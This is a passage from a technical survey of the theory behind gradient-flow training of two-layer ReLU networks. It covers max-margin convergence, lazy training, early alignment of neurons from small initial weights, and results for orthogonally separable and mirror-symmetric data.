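*On the global convergence of gradient flow for wide shallow models* (Petit, Poon and Peyré, 2026) covers attention layers and activations such as GELU, but again assumes that a limit exists. Its theorem also applies only to flows whose weights converge to a finite distribution, which excludes logistic loss on separable data. The paper mentions, as a possible route, a general principle that gives conditions for Wasserstein flows to approach their stationary set, but nobody has yet applied it to neural networks.

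*Neural Networks of Outcome Weighted Learning for Individualized Treatment Rules* (2026) adapts Chizat and Bach's argument to losses that weight examples differently, and shows that any limit of the normalised measure is a maximum-margin solution. *Quantitative Convergence of Wasserstein Gradient Flows of Kernel Mean Discrepancies* (2026) gives polynomial convergence rates for infinitely wide ReLU networks, but only locally, and only for squared loss with inputs distributed uniformly on a sphere.

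### A guarantee at finite width

Ji and Telgarsky avoid both convergence assumptions for squared-ReLU networks of finite width, but they require a condition on the neurons' directions. They fix the output signs and assume that inputs have length at most 1 and that the initial loss is below ℓ(0).

The first result is that the limit divides the squared norm optimally among the final directions of the surviving neurons. If the margin is poor, the cause is therefore the neurons' directions, not their lengths.

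The second result adds a covering condition. At some time t₀, every point on the sphere must be within ε of a neuron of each sign, and each neuron's final direction must be within ε of its direction at t₀. The limiting normalised margin is then at least γ₁ − 4ε.

The 4ε comes from moving each piece of an optimal measure's mass to the nearest neuron of the same sign. That neuron was at most ε away at t₀ and moves by at most ε afterwards, so each piece of mass moves by at most 2ε. For inputs of length at most 1, σ(u·x)² changes by at most twice the distance that u moves, which is at most 4ε.

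(The proposition as printed sets a neuron's final direction to zero if its share of the squared norm vanishes. Read literally, the covering condition would then require every neuron to keep a positive share, which is possible only if the final margin is itself at most 4ε. The bound does hold with the neurons' actual directions, because a neuron whose direction stayed better than those in use would gain share.)

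Covering a sphere in d dimensions takes at least 2(1/ε)^(d−1) neurons of each sign. For d = 10 and ε = 0.1, this is two billion of each sign, and the margin is still only guaranteed to be within 0.4 of the best, on a scale where γ₁ cannot exceed 1. The condition on final directions is also hard to check before training ends.

Telgarsky (2022), in *Feature selection with gradient descent on two-layer networks in low-rotation regimes*, removes the uncertainty about directions by preventing the hidden weight vectors from rotating. Gradient flow on the remaining parameters then reaches the global maximum margin at finite width, with no convergence assumption, but the width is again exponential. For two-bit parity, where the label depends on whether two of the d input bits agree, the required width is of order d^d, or about 10²⁶ for d = 20.

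Telgarsky also trained ordinary ReLU networks on this parity problem with d = 20 and 64 examples. Neurons rotated less in a network of 256 neurons than in one of 16, and a few neurons held a larger share of the total norm. This fits the idea that a wide network mostly selects neurons that already point in useful directions. However, the neurons that grew most also rotated most, so forbidding rotation removes something that real training uses.

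Far smaller widths may be enough in practice. Bach and Chizat trained ReLU networks to reproduce a target network with 10 neurons in 100 dimensions, with 30 runs at each width. The success rate rose quickly towards 1 as the width increased beyond 10. The experiment used squared loss, so it tests whether wide networks escape bad solutions, not whether they maximise the margin.

### Simpler training with proven rates

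Convergence is much easier to prove when part of the network stays fixed. Chizat and Bach analyse two such cases for the exponential loss, using gradient descent with finite steps.

In one setting, each neuron keeps its initial direction and only its length changes. A step of size η multiplies the squared length of neuron j by roughly 1 + 4ηJ(u_j), so neurons with larger J(u_j) grow exponentially relative to the others. This update is close to online mirror ascent, a standard method in convex optimisation. The standard analysis shows that, with steps proportional to 1/√t, the best margin found by step t is within order (log t)/√t of the largest margin available with those directions. That margin approaches γ₁ as the directions fill the sphere, but this can again require a number of neurons exponential in the dimension.

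In the other, the hidden weights stay at their random initial values and only the output weights change. The model is then linear in its trained parameters. As the width grows, it tends to a kernel support vector machine, which maximises the margin under a different norm. To compare the two norms, write a function as

f(x) = ∫ σ(u·x) g(u) dτ(u),

where τ is the uniform distribution over hidden directions. The square of the kernel norm is the smallest possible ∫ g² dτ, while the variation norm corresponds to the smallest ∫ |g| dτ, up to a constant factor.

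The two norms differ for a function made of a single neuron. Approximating it means concentrating g on a small patch of directions. If the patch has area δ and g equals 1/δ there, ∫ |g| dτ is 1 but ∫ g² dτ is 1/δ, which grows without limit as the patch shrinks. A finite kernel norm therefore rules out sharp features. According to Bach and Chizat, the norm is infinite unless the function has at least d/2 derivatives.

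| Trained weights | Margin maximised in the limit | Proven rate |
|---|---|---|
| Output layer only | Kernel norm | 1/√t |
| Lengths only, directions fixed | Best for the given directions | (log t)/√t |
| Both layers | Variation norm, if training converges | None |

The rates apply to the margin of the best iterate so far, at finite width. With random features, about 1/ε² neurons are typically enough to approximate a function in the kernel space with error ε, even in high dimension, so the kernel machine does not need exponential width.

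### Test error when few directions matter

Chizat and Bach compared the two kinds of training on ReLU networks with 1,000 neurons. The first two input coordinates came from nine small disks on a 3-by-3 grid, and each disk had a random label. The remaining coordinates were uniform noise.

When the inputs had only the two informative coordinates, training both layers produced decision boundaries made of straight segments, while training only the output layer produced smooth curves. The straight segments reflect the variation norm's tendency to give solutions with few neurons. In higher dimensions, training both layers gave lower test error. The comparison covered a range of sample sizes at d = 15 and a range of dimensions at 256 examples, with 20 runs for each setting.

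Lower bounds on the two margins offer an explanation. Let Δ_r be the largest distance between the classes that can be achieved by projecting the inputs onto an r-dimensional subspace, and let R bound the length of the inputs. When Δ_r is small, γ₁ is at least of order (Δ_r/R)^((r+3)/2), up to an arbitrarily small change in the exponent. The corresponding bound for the kernel margin has the full dimension d in place of r. In this experiment r = 2, so the exponents at d = 15 are about 2.5 for γ₁ and 9 for the kernel margin. Standard generalisation bounds then limit the test error to a term of order 1/(γ₁√n), plus smaller terms.

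Both are lower bounds on the margin, so they do not by themselves prove that the kernel machine is worse. Two-bit parity separates the two more firmly. Telgarsky cites earlier work showing that every kernel method needs on the order of d²/ε examples to reach test error ε on this task, while the global maximum-margin network needs about d/ε.

The experiments do not show directly that training reached γ₁. Chizat and Bach plotted the final margin against width, but they know of no convex method that computes the optimum in high dimension, so they had no exact value to compare it with. The networks also used ReLU on finite training sets, a case the theorem does not cover.

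### Starting from large weights

A network can behave like a kernel method for a long time even when both layers are trained. When the initial weights are large, a small relative change in them is enough to change the outputs substantially, so the network can fit the data before its neurons change direction noticeably. During this period, called the tangent-kernel regime or lazy training, it behaves like a linear model in the features of the neural tangent kernel, which are the gradients of f(x) at the initial weights. The linear theorem then predicts that the network approaches the maximum-margin separator for those fixed features.

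On separable data this stage ends because the weights keep growing until the linear approximation fails. Chizat and Bach observed both stages in one run on two-dimensional data. They drew the initial weights of a ReLU network from a Gaussian with standard deviation 40 and used a small constant step. The classifier first approached the maximum-margin solution for the tangent kernel, and much later approached the one for the variation norm. To make the intermediate stage visible, they had to choose an initial step size inversely proportional to the scale of the weights.

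Ji and Telgarsky trained a network with 10,000 squared-ReLU neurons, and its prediction surface was also far from the tangent-kernel solution, so large width alone does not keep a network in the tangent-kernel regime.

The tangent kernel still gives a lower bound on the final margin. Let γ_ntk be the largest margin that very wide networks can reach with their initial gradient features. Telgarsky proved that a ReLU network with standard random initialisation and width of order 1/γ_ntk², up to logarithmic factors, reaches a normalised margin of at least γ_ntk/4096 when gradient flow trains both layers. The constant is small, but the result assumes neither infinite width nor convergence. It also shows that gradient flow can escape some KKT points with poor margins, which Lyu and Li's theorem alone does not rule out. The proof tracks the weights until they have moved a distance of order √m, whereas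 a pure tangent-kernel analysis covers only distances of order 1.

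## Early training from small weights: neurons settle on a few directions

With small initial weights, unlike large ones, the neurons change direction while the network's output is still close to zero, and the network fits the data only afterwards. This is a second kind of directional convergence, of individual neurons rather than the whole parameter vector. The directions the neurons settle on often determine which KKT point training reaches.

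### One neuron near zero

Under gradient flow, a ReLU neuron with weights w_j and v_j obeys

dw_j/dt = v_j D_j and dv_j/dt = w_j·D_j, where D_j = Σ_i g_i y_i x_i.

The sum runs over the examples on which the neuron is active, and g_i = −ℓ′(q_i) is the weight of example i in the gradient. Both v_j² and ‖w_j‖² change at the rate 2v_j w_j·D_j, so v_j² − ‖w_j‖² stays constant throughout training, whatever the loss. If a neuron starts balanced, with |v_j| = ‖w_j‖, it stays balanced and its output weight keeps its sign.

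Suppose now that all weights have size ε. The network's outputs are then of order ε², every margin is close to zero, and g_i is close to 1 for the exponential loss. (For the logistic loss it is close to 1/2, which only halves the speed.) D_j depends only on which examples the neuron is active on, so the neurons no longer influence one another. For a balanced neuron with direction u = w/‖w‖ and v > 0,

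du/dt = the tangential gradient of G at u, and d log‖w‖/dt = G(u),

where G(u) = Σ_i y_i σ(u·x_i). For v < 0 both right-hand sides change sign. Neurons with positive output weights therefore climb G on the unit sphere, and neurons with negative ones descend it.

The norm does not appear in the equation for u, so the time a neuron takes to turn does not depend on ε. For the norm to reach order 1, log‖w‖ must rise by log(1/ε), which takes time of order log(1/ε). If ε is small enough, the neuron therefore finishes turning long before its norm reaches order 1.

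G is linear on each cone of directions that are active on the same examples. A critical direction inside such a cone must be parallel to the cone's vector D, so each cone contains at most one. Many contain none, because neither D nor −D lies in the cone.

### Three directions for two points

We can work out by hand how a balanced neuron with v > 0 behaves on the two-point dataset x₁ = (1, 1/4) and x₂ = (−1, 1/4), with both labels +1.

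| Active at the start on | Share of all directions | Turns towards | Growth rate of log‖w‖ after turning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both points | 7.8% | (0, 1) | 0.50 |
| x₁ only | 42.2% | x₁/‖x₁‖ | 1.03 |
| x₂ only | 42.2% | x₂/‖x₂‖ | 1.03 |
| Neither point | 7.8% | Does not move | 0 |

A balanced neuron with v < 0 never grows, because G is nowhere negative on this dataset.

When a neuron is active only on x₁, gradient flow adds multiples of x₁ to its weight vector w, so the part of w along x₁ grows while the perpendicular part stays constant. A neuron that starts 60 degrees from x₁ comes within 1 degree of it after 4.1 units of time, by which point its norm has grown about 50-fold. If the initial norm was 10^(−6), the norm is then only 5 × 10^(−5), and it reaches 0.1 at 11.4 units. If the initial norm was 10^(−12), the norm reaches 0.1 at 24.9 units, but turning to within 1 degree of x₁ still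 takes 4.1.

### Why some starts end badly

The direction (0, 1) is a strict local maximum of G, although G is less than half its value at x₁/‖x₁‖ there. If the positive neurons that start active on at least one point are all active on both, they turn towards (0, 1) and behave like a single neuron. Training then ends in the poor stationary direction with normalised margin 1/8. Making ε smaller does not prevent this, because it only gives the neurons more time to align.

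A single positive neuron that starts active on exactly one point can change the outcome. Suppose one neuron starts active on x₂ only and another on both points. The first neuron fits x₂ at time about 0.97 log(1/ε), when the second points upwards and has a norm of only about ε^0.51. Once x₂ is fitted, its weight in the gradient falls, so the gradient from x₁ turns the second neuron sideways until it is no longer active on x₂. The second neuron then turns towards x₁ and fits it at time about 1.47 log(1/ε). Each point now has its own neuron, which gives the largest possible margin.

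From small balanced weights, the poor direction therefore requires that no positive neuron starts active on exactly one point. With random directions and signs, this outcome has probability 4.4% at width 2 and 0.2% at width 10. (The 0.61% in the earlier discussion of this dataset covered only starts in which the second neuron is active on neither point.)

### The original account and what it left out

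Maennel, Bousquet and Gelly (2018), in *Gradient Descent Quantizes ReLU Network Features*, introduced G and described these two stages. They had noticed that a network with 200 hidden neurons, trained on five points on a line, usually learned linear interpolation from small initial weights but a much more irregular curve from larger ones. When the weights started small, the kinks in the function moved and lined up while the training loss stayed almost constant.

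Maennel and colleagues' main theorem is that as ε tends to zero, the learned function tends to one of finitely many functions determined by the training data, regardless of the network's width. For n inputs on a line, each of these functions has at most 2n + 1 kinks. Neurons that grow faster start to affect the learned function earlier. They also show that adding neurons one at a time, and training to convergence after each addition, could produce the same functions.

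The argument works in the limit ε → 0, where the equation for u is exact. For finite ε, it bounds neither the error nor the turning time. Both bounds are needed because the approximation breaks down after a time of order log(1/ε), when the neurons become large enough to affect the output.

In *Early Neuron Alignment in Two-layer ReLU Networks with Small Initialization*, Min, Mallada and Vidal (2023) give both bounds for a restricted class of data. They assume that the inner product of any two inputs is positive if their labels match and negative if they differ, and that after normalisation it is at least μ in absolute value. A neuron with v > 0 can then switch on only for positive examples and off only for negative ones, so its activity pattern changes at most n times. While it is active on k examples, the next change comes within a time of order 1/(k√μ). Summing these times over k gives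 a total turning time of order (log n)/√μ.

By then, every positive neuron is either active on exactly the positive examples or inactive on all of them, and it stays that way. If it started active on at least one positive example, it cannot end up inactive. (The two-point dataset does not meet the assumption, since x₁ and x₂ share a label but have a negative inner product. This is why its positive neurons can split into three groups.)

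The neurons must finish turning before the approximation fails, so ε must be at most of order exp(−(n/√μ) log n), divided by the square root of the width. For 100 examples and μ = 1/4, this is about 10^(−400), ignoring constants. In practice, far larger weights seem to be enough. Min and colleagues trained 50 neurons to tell handwritten zeros from ones, with centred images and initial weights of about 10^(−6). The neurons were well aligned after about 2,000 steps, and the loss began to fall after about 3,000.

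### General data and deeper networks

Kumar and Haupt (2024), in *Directional Convergence Near Small Initializations and Saddles in Two-Homogeneous Neural Networks*, drop the assumptions on the data. In place of G they use the neural correlation function

N(θ) = Σ_i y_i f(x_i),

which for a single neuron equals v‖w‖G(u). Their theorem covers definable networks of degree 2 with the squared or logistic loss. It says that for small enough ε the weights stay of order ε until they either point approximately towards a KKT point of the problem of maximising N on the unit sphere, or become much smaller than they were at the start. For a two-layer network, the same holds for each neuron separately.

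The proof compares θ(t)/ε with the gradient ascent path on N from the same starting direction. Ji and Telgarsky's inequality for tangential gradients implies that this path converges in direction or shrinks to zero. One then picks a time T by which this path has nearly converged, and then chooses ε small enough that the two paths stay close until T.

For ReLU, the climbing path may not be unique. Kumar and Haupt give the example u₁|u₂|, for which a path starting at (1, 0) can stay there for any length of time before leaving. No single T works for every such path, so the theorem assumes that only one path leads from the starting direction. This assumption always holds for squared ReLU. For ReLU, it is plausible for almost every starting direction, but nobody has proved it in general.

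In networks of degree L > 2, weights of size ε have gradients of size ε^(L−1), which is much smaller. *Early Directional Convergence in Deep Homogeneous Neural Networks for Small Initializations* proves a similar result on a time scale of 1/ε^(L−2), again without ReLU. In one experiment, a network of 20 squared-ReLU neurons with both layers trained (L = 3) settled on a direction in which only one neuron had noticeable weights. For ReLU networks with more than two layers, the question appears wide open, according to the survey *Compressive Sensing* (2026).

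The results above do not specify how small ε must be for a given dataset. Boursier and Flammarion (2024), in *Early Alignment in Two-Layer Networks Training is a Two-Edged Sword*, give an explicit threshold for ReLU and leaky ReLU. They scale the initial weights by 1/√m, where m is the width, and assume that |v_j| ≥ ‖w_j‖ at the start and that G has no saddle points. If ε is below the threshold, then after a time of order log(1/ε) nearly every neuron is either aligned with a critical direction of G or inactive on all the data. The threshold depends on the data but not on m, so the theorem holds in the infinite-width limit.

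Neurons that start almost exactly opposite to their vector D are the exceptions, and can take arbitrarily long to turn. Saddle points of G would cause similar delays, but G has none in two dimensions or on the datasets for which researchers have followed training from start to finish. On most of those datasets, G has only one or two critical directions.

*SGD Selects Initialization-Dependent Representation in Overparameterized ReLU Networks* (2026) finds the same order of events when each update uses a single example. It does so by comparing blocks of these updates with single steps on the average gradient.

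### When alignment prevents fitting

If all neurons gather in a few directions, a very wide network can act like a narrow one. This favours simple functions, but the network may then be unable to fit the data. Boursier and Flammarion prove that this failure occurs for a family of regression problems with three data points. In one of these problems, the inputs are (−0.9, 1), (0, 1) and (0.9, 1), and the targets are 1, 0.1 and 1. Two ReLU neurons can fit these points exactly, but a network of any width trained from small initial weights ends up at the best linear fit, which predicts 0.7 at all three.

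The three inputs have positive inner products with one another, so every positive neuron that is active on any of them turns towards Σ_i y_i x_i, which points straight up, and becomes active on all three. The neurons then grow together and act as one linear function. At the best linear fit, the prediction is too low by 0.3 at the outer points and too high by 0.6 in the middle. Reducing these errors would require a positive neuron that is active on only one side, and none remains. Growing a neuron with a negative output weight would only increase the loss, because it would subtract a convex function from a prediction that must become more convex to fit the data.

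Maennel and colleagues had already noticed that such data leave only one direction in the limit ε → 0. Realistic small weights do no better on this dataset, since Boursier and Flammarion's theorem applies to every ε below a fixed positive threshold. Maennel and colleagues had expected them to do better because some neurons would still point in other directions and could grow later.

More data does not always help either. *Simplicity bias and optimization threshold in two-layer ReLU networks* (2024) shows, for a restricted data model in d dimensions, that the learned function stays close to the least-squares fit when there are more than about d³ log d examples, however wide the network is.

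Chizat and Bach's theorems for infinitely wide networks do not contradict this. They argue that a network that starts with neurons in every direction always keeps some in the useful ones, but their argument needs a differentiable activation. The two-point dataset shows how it fails without one. At 14 degrees from the vertical, a neuron switches between being active on both points and being active on x₁ only. Positive neurons on one side of this boundary turn towards the vertical at 0.12 radians per unit of time, and those on the other side turn away from it at 0.91, so a gap with no neurons opens immediately. With a differentiable activation, neighbouring neurons have nearly equal velocities and no such gap can form.

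### From one plateau to the next

Once the first neurons have grown, the rest may still be tiny. With the squared loss, training then often slows down near a saddle point, where some neurons fit part of the data and the others are close to zero. Kumar and Haupt's 2024 paper shows that near certain saddles of this kind, the small neurons change direction again, now following the correlation function computed from the remaining errors y_i − f(x_i) instead of the labels.

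Kumar and Haupt (2025) follow the path of the weights from zero to the first such saddle in *Towards Understanding Gradient Flow Dynamics of Homogeneous Neural Networks Beyond the Origin*, for networks with locally Lipschitz gradients. If the weights first align with a KKT direction θ* at which N is positive and has a suitably strict local maximum, their path afterwards stays close to that of a network started exactly along θ*, so the early direction determines which saddle they reach first. For degree 2, the weights take about log(1/ε)/(2N(θ*)) units of time to leave the neighbourhood of zero.

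Their simplest example is the model f(x) = θ₁²x₁ + θ₂²x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are now the coordinates of a single input. The training inputs are (1, 0) and (0, 1), with targets 4 and 1. If the two weights start small and equal, θ₁ becomes large at time about log(1/ε)/16 and θ₂ at time about log(1/ε)/4. Between these times, the weights stay near the saddle (2, 0), and they then converge to (2, 1).

*Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) describes this process for two-layer networks in general. Near each stationary point, the active neurons are in equilibrium while the dormant ones evolve independently, until one of them grows large enough to become active. *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks* (2026) shows that networks without an activation function stay near each saddle for a time of order log(1/ε), then jump away in a time of order 1.

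In May 2026, Town, Lewis and colleagues published the first rigorous proof of a full sequence of jumps for ReLU networks, for the squared loss and orthogonal inputs, in *Mildly Overparameterized ReLU Networks on Orthogonal Data*. They write the norm of each dormant neuron as ε^c and measure time in units of log(1/ε). The exponent c starts at 1 and falls at the rate ‖D_j‖, and the neuron activates when c reaches zero. The other dormant neurons then turn towards their new vectors D_j but keep the growth they have already made, as the upward-pointing neuron in the two-point example does when it enters its second stage with c ≈ 0.51. They leave the case of more general data open.

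With the exponential or logistic loss, the path may approach a saddle at infinity between jumps instead of an ordinary saddle point. In the two-point example, the neuron that has fitted x₂ keeps growing slowly while the other is still small, so the path does not settle at a finite point. Kumar and Haupt's 2025 paper allows for such saddles, but it assumes that the path leading to one converges in direction, and its analysis ends at the first one.

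## Separable data for which the final classifier is known

Small initial weights cause neurons to move towards a few directions, but for most datasets researchers cannot predict which classifier training will then produce. For some linearly separable datasets, they can predict it for networks of ordinary width from the inner products or the symmetry of the inputs. The classifier is not always the maximum-margin separator, and on one family of datasets its margin is smaller than necessary.

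### Inputs that agree within each class

Phuong and Lampert (2021), in *The Inductive Bias of ReLU Networks on Orthogonally Separable Data*, call a dataset orthogonally separable if

x_i·x_j > 0 when y_i = y_j, and x_i·x_j ≤ 0 when y_i ≠ y_j.

Min, Mallada and Vidal used a slightly stronger form of this condition in their early-alignment theorem. Under the stronger condition, a ReLU neuron with v > 0 can switch on only for positive examples and off only for negative ones.

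This restriction holds throughout training, not only while the weights are small. The neuron's input w·x_k changes at the rate

v Σ_i g_i y_i x_i·x_k,

where the sum runs over the examples on which the neuron is active and g_i > 0 is again the weight of example i in the gradient. No term is negative if x_k is a positive example, and none is positive if x_k is a negative one.

Phuong and Lampert start from small balanced weights, so early alignment leaves one group of neurons active on exactly the positive examples, another on exactly the negative ones, and the rest inactive on all the data. From then on, the loss on each class depends on only one group, which behaves like a linear network trained on that class alone. Ji and Telgarsky's theorems for linear networks then give the limit.

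Let w₊ be the shortest vector with w·x_i ≥ 1 on every positive example, and w₋ the shortest with w·x_i ≥ 1 on every negative example. The first group converges in direction to w₊ and the second to w₋. If both groups survive, the learned function is, up to a positive factor,

f(x) = σ(w₊·x) − σ(w₋·x).

Phuong and Lampert did not determine the relative size of the two terms. Min, Zhu and Vidal (2025), in *Neural Collapse under Gradient Flow on Shallow ReLU Networks*, derived it from the KKT conditions.

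This classifier is usually not linear. For example, if the positive example is (2, 0) and the negative example is (−1/2, −√3/2), then w₊ = (1/2, 0) and w₋ = (−1/2, −√3/2). Where both neurons are active, the decision boundary is perpendicular to w₊ − w₋ ≈ (1, 0.87), which is about 19 degrees from the maximum-margin direction (1/2, √3/2). Both neurons output zero on a 60-degree wedge of inputs. Neurons that start inside this wedge are inactive on both examples and never move, so their initial weights determine the predicted class for inputs in the wedge.

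The theorem gives a probability of 1 − 2^(−m) at width m, but the proof shows only that at least one group is non-empty with that probability. If the other group is empty, the network never learns the corresponding class. A neuron always joins the first group if it starts with v > 0 and is active on a given positive example, which happens with probability 1/4. Both groups are therefore non-empty with probability at least 1 − 2(3/4)^m, which is 89% at width 10.

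Phuong and Lampert trained a network with 100 hidden neurons on 500 examples in 20 dimensions, using random batches of 50 and initial weights scaled down by a factor of 20. After training, all but two singular values of the hidden-weight matrix were close to zero, and most neurons had a cosine above 0.9 with the predicted direction.

To get such data, they drew Gaussian points and kept only those that fell in two opposite orthants and met one further linear condition, about one draw in a million. For ten independent random inputs with random labels in high dimension, each of the 45 pairs meets the pairwise condition with probability 1/2, so the probability that all of them do is about 3 × 10^(−14). Min, Zhu and Vidal report that simple real data come close to meeting this condition, but it is still a very strong assumption.

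### Why every KKT point is optimal on these data

*Gradient Descent on Two-layer Nets*, by Lyu, Wang, Li and Arora, shows that every KKT point computes the same function on orthogonally separable data, so one can identify the limit without following the whole training path.

Take a neuron with v_j > 0 at a KKT point, and suppose that example i contributes to its weights, so that λ_i s_ij > 0. The first KKT equation gives

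w_j·x_i = v_j y_i Σ_k λ_k s_kj (y_k x_k)·(y_i x_i).

No term in the sum is negative, and the term k = i is positive. But s_ij > 0 requires w_j·x_i ≥ 0, so y_i must be +1. Only positive examples contribute to this neuron. Their inner products with one another are positive, so the neuron is active on every positive example, and

w_j = v_j Σ_{y_i = +1} λ_i x_i.

The sum is the same for every neuron with v_j > 0, so all of them point in one direction. On the positive examples, the group acts as the single vector Σ_j v_j w_j, which meets the KKT conditions of a linear margin problem and so must equal w₊. Because the layers are balanced at a KKT point, the group contributes 2‖w₊‖ to the squared norm. Every KKT point therefore has

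‖θ‖² = 2(‖w₊‖ + ‖w₋‖).

One of the KKT points is the global optimum, so all of them are.

The KKT argument does not need two of Phuong and Lampert's assumptions. They describe small initial weights as crucial, and they require the support vectors of each class to span the whole input space. Once the loss falls below Lyu and Li's threshold, training leads to the function above, whatever the initial scale was. The training path matters only for showing that the loss gets that low.

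Wang and Pilanci (2021) reach the same conclusion by duality in *The Convex Geometry of Backpropagation*. They list every pattern of active examples that a neuron can have and assign two vectors to each pattern, one for each output sign. Minimising the sum of the vectors' lengths is then a convex problem equivalent to the margin problem. They show that a KKT point of the network problem solves the convex one exactly when M(λ) ≤ 1, the condition that the poor limit on the two-point dataset violated.

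On orthogonally separable data the test always succeeds. For any unit vector u,

Σ_i λ_i y_i σ(u·x_i) ≤ ‖Σ_{active, y_i = +1} λ_i x_i‖ ≤ ‖Σ_{y_i = +1} λ_i x_i‖ = 1,

and the same argument for the negative examples bounds the sum from below by −1. The second inequality holds because adding vectors with positive inner products only makes the total longer. The final equality follows from ‖w_j‖ = v_j. On the two-point dataset the inputs partly cancel instead, so the sum is shorter than either of its terms.

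The convex problem is more useful for proofs than for computation. Wang and Pilanci's bound on the number of patterns is about 10^38 for 500 examples in 20 dimensions.

### More than two classes

Wang and Pilanci also state a version for several classes, with a separate network to distinguish each class from the rest. They assume that inputs from the same class have positive inner products and inputs from different classes do not, but this is not enough for the result to hold. Let (1, 1/4), (−1, 1/4) and (0, −1) belong to three different classes. The first two inputs both have negative labels when training the network for the third class, so the two-point dataset arises again. The network can end with the same poor margin if all its neurons with v < 0 start active on both of those inputs.

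Min, Zhu and Vidal instead use one shared hidden layer and the cross-entropy loss, the standard multi-class form of the logistic loss. In the limit, each class has its own group of neurons, all pointing in that class's maximum-margin direction. The proof requires inputs from the same class to be clustered much more tightly than in the two-class case. With three classes and inputs of equal length, they must lie within about 35 degrees of one another. Every neuron must also start fairly close to the direction of one class, which rarely happens with random initialisation when there are many classes. Min, Zhu and Vidal believe that the clustering condition is unnecessary in practice.

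### Mirror-image data and the best network

Lyu, Wang and colleagues study leaky ReLU networks with slope α on linearly separable data that contain −x with label −y whenever they contain x with label y. Adding a negated copy of every example, with its label flipped, produces such data. On these data, the network with the largest normalised margin is linear.

To see this, take any network f whose margins are all at least q. By symmetry, the function −f(−x) also has margins of at least q on every example, and so does the average

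h(x) = ½[f(x) − f(−x)].

This average pairs every neuron with an opposite one. Leaky ReLU satisfies σ(z) − σ(−z) = (1 + α)z, so the kinks cancel:

h(x) = ((1 + α)/2) Σ_j v_j w_j·x.

Let w* be the unit maximum-margin separator and γ* its margin. A linear function with coefficient vector β has a margin of at most γ*‖β‖, so

q ≤ γ* · ((1 + α)/2) · Σ_j |v_j| ‖w_j‖ ≤ γ* · ((1 + α)/4) · ‖θ‖².

Two neurons reach this bound with ‖θ‖ = 1. One has w = w*/2 and v = 1/2, the other has both signs reversed, and together they compute

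f(x) = ((1 + α)/4) w*·x.

Equality in the bound also requires w_j = v_j w* for every neuron j. The network then equals Aσ(w*·x) − Bσ(−w*·x) for some A, B ≥ 0 with A + B = 1/2. Its smallest margin is γ* times the smaller of A + αB and αA + B, and this margin is largest when A = B = 1/4. Every global optimum with ‖θ‖ = 1 therefore computes the linear function ((1 + α)/4) w*·x.

*When Are Bias-Free ReLU Networks Effectively Linear Networks?* (2024) uses a related decomposition,

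σ(z) = ((1 + α)/2) z + ((1 − α)/2) |z|.

A two-layer network without biases is therefore a linear function plus an even function, which takes the same value at x and −x. If the dataset is not linearly separable after mirror images are added, such a network cannot fit it at any width, because the linear part alone would have to separate the data. The symmetry is also incompatible with ordinary biases, because a bias acts as a constant input of 1, which would have to be −1 in the mirror image.

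Even on mirror-image data, some KKT points are not optimal, so the training path matters. Lyu, Wang and colleagues give a ReLU example in which (1, −1), (1, 0) and (1, 1) have label +1 and their mirror images have label −1. A network with three neurons, pointing along (1, 1), (1, −1) and (−1, 0), is a KKT point with a normalised margin of 0.207, but the best possible is 0.25. They construct similar points for leaky ReLU.

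### From small weights to the linear classifier

Their main theorem is that gradient flow from small Gaussian weights converges to the optimal linear function with probability 1 − 2^(−(m−1)), where m is the network's width. The proof divides training into three phases.

**Alignment.** The early-phase function G is linear on mirror-image data, because the kinks cancel within each pair. Write G(w) = μ·w, where μ = ((1 + α)/2) Σ_i y_i x_i, and let μ̂ be the unit vector along μ. While the outputs are close to zero, each neuron obeys

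dw/dt = vμ and dv/dt = μ·w,

apart from a constant factor in the speed. The quantity w·μ̂ + v grows like e^(‖μ‖t), w·μ̂ − v shrinks at the same rate, and the part of w perpendicular to μ stays constant. Each neuron therefore approaches the direction (μ̂, 1) or its opposite, depending on the initial sign of w·μ̂ + v. The initial weights need not be balanced. The theorem fails to cover only the case where all m neurons have the same sign, which has probability 50% at width 2 and 0.2% at width 10.

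**Comparison with two neurons.** The neurons in each group are now nearly proportional to one another. A group of exactly proportional neurons follows the same path as a single neuron, so the network moves almost like a network of width 2. As the initial scale tends to zero, the difference between the paths of these two networks vanishes over any fixed period after alignment.

This step relies on the technical assumptions that μ·x_i ≠ 0 for every example and that gradient flow has only one possible continuation from the aligned states. A slight change in the data can ensure the first. Kinks can violate the second, as in Kumar and Haupt's example, and Lyu, Wang and colleagues leave open how to remove it.

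**Infinite time.** The two-neuron network converges to

(w₁, w₂, v₁, v₂) = ½(w*, −w*, 1, −1).

(The paper has 1/4, but a unit vector requires 1/2.) The comparison holds only over finite times, so it does not yet show what the wider network does. A small difference could grow afterwards, and a real network starts at a fixed scale rather than in the limit of zero scale.

To close the gap, Lyu, Wang and colleagues adapt Ji and Telgarsky's convergence argument. They show that if the norm of θ is large enough and its direction is close enough to a local optimum of the normalised margin, gradient flow converges to a nearby direction with the same margin as that optimum. When the initial weights are small enough, the wide network comes close enough to a global optimum for this result to apply, and every global optimum computes the same linear function.

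The theorem requires sufficiently small initial weights but does not give the threshold, which can depend on the random draw. A separate experiment used a network of 100 leaky ReLU neurons, trained on 10 to 100 random points in 50 dimensions, labelled by a linear rule. The theorem does not cover this network because its neurons have biases. The network's test error was within two percentage points of a support vector machine's at every sample size and lower at eight of the ten sizes, so the two classifiers were similar but not identical.

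### Three added points can spoil the margin

Without the mirror images, the same early alignment can lead to a poor result. Lyu, Wang and colleagues take any linearly separable dataset with unit maximum-margin separator w*, choose a unit vector w⊥ perpendicular to it, and add three examples with label +1:

Hw*, εw* + Kw⊥ and εw* − Kw⊥.

Here H and K are large and ε is small. The maximum-margin separator is still w*, now with margin ε, and the last two points are its only support vectors.

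The distant point Hw* dominates early training. Neurons with v > 0 turn towards w*, where the activation has slope 1 at this point. Neurons with v < 0 turn towards −w*, where the slope is only α, so their log‖w‖ grows roughly α times as fast as that of neurons with v > 0. If all neurons start with size s, those with v < 0 have size about s^(1−α) when the others reach order 1, which tends to zero as s does.

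The network then behaves like a single leaky ReLU neuron. One such neuron can classify all the data, because it gives negative outputs on the other side of its boundary. For small enough initial weights, training converges to

f(x) = ½σ(w*·x), with ‖θ‖ = 1.

This happens unless every neuron starts with v < 0, so it has probability 1 − 2^(−m). The decision boundary is linear, but the normalised margin is only ε/2. When K exceeds roughly 2ε/(1 − α), a network with separate neurons for the last two points has a larger normalised margin.

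With w* = (0, 1), w⊥ = (1, 0), ε = 1/4 and K = 1, those two points are the two-point dataset, and ε/2 is the poor margin of 1/8 found there. With small balanced weights, a ReLU network usually avoids that margin on the two points alone. Adding the point Hw* makes the corresponding outcome almost certain for leaky ReLU, and widening the network makes it even more likely.

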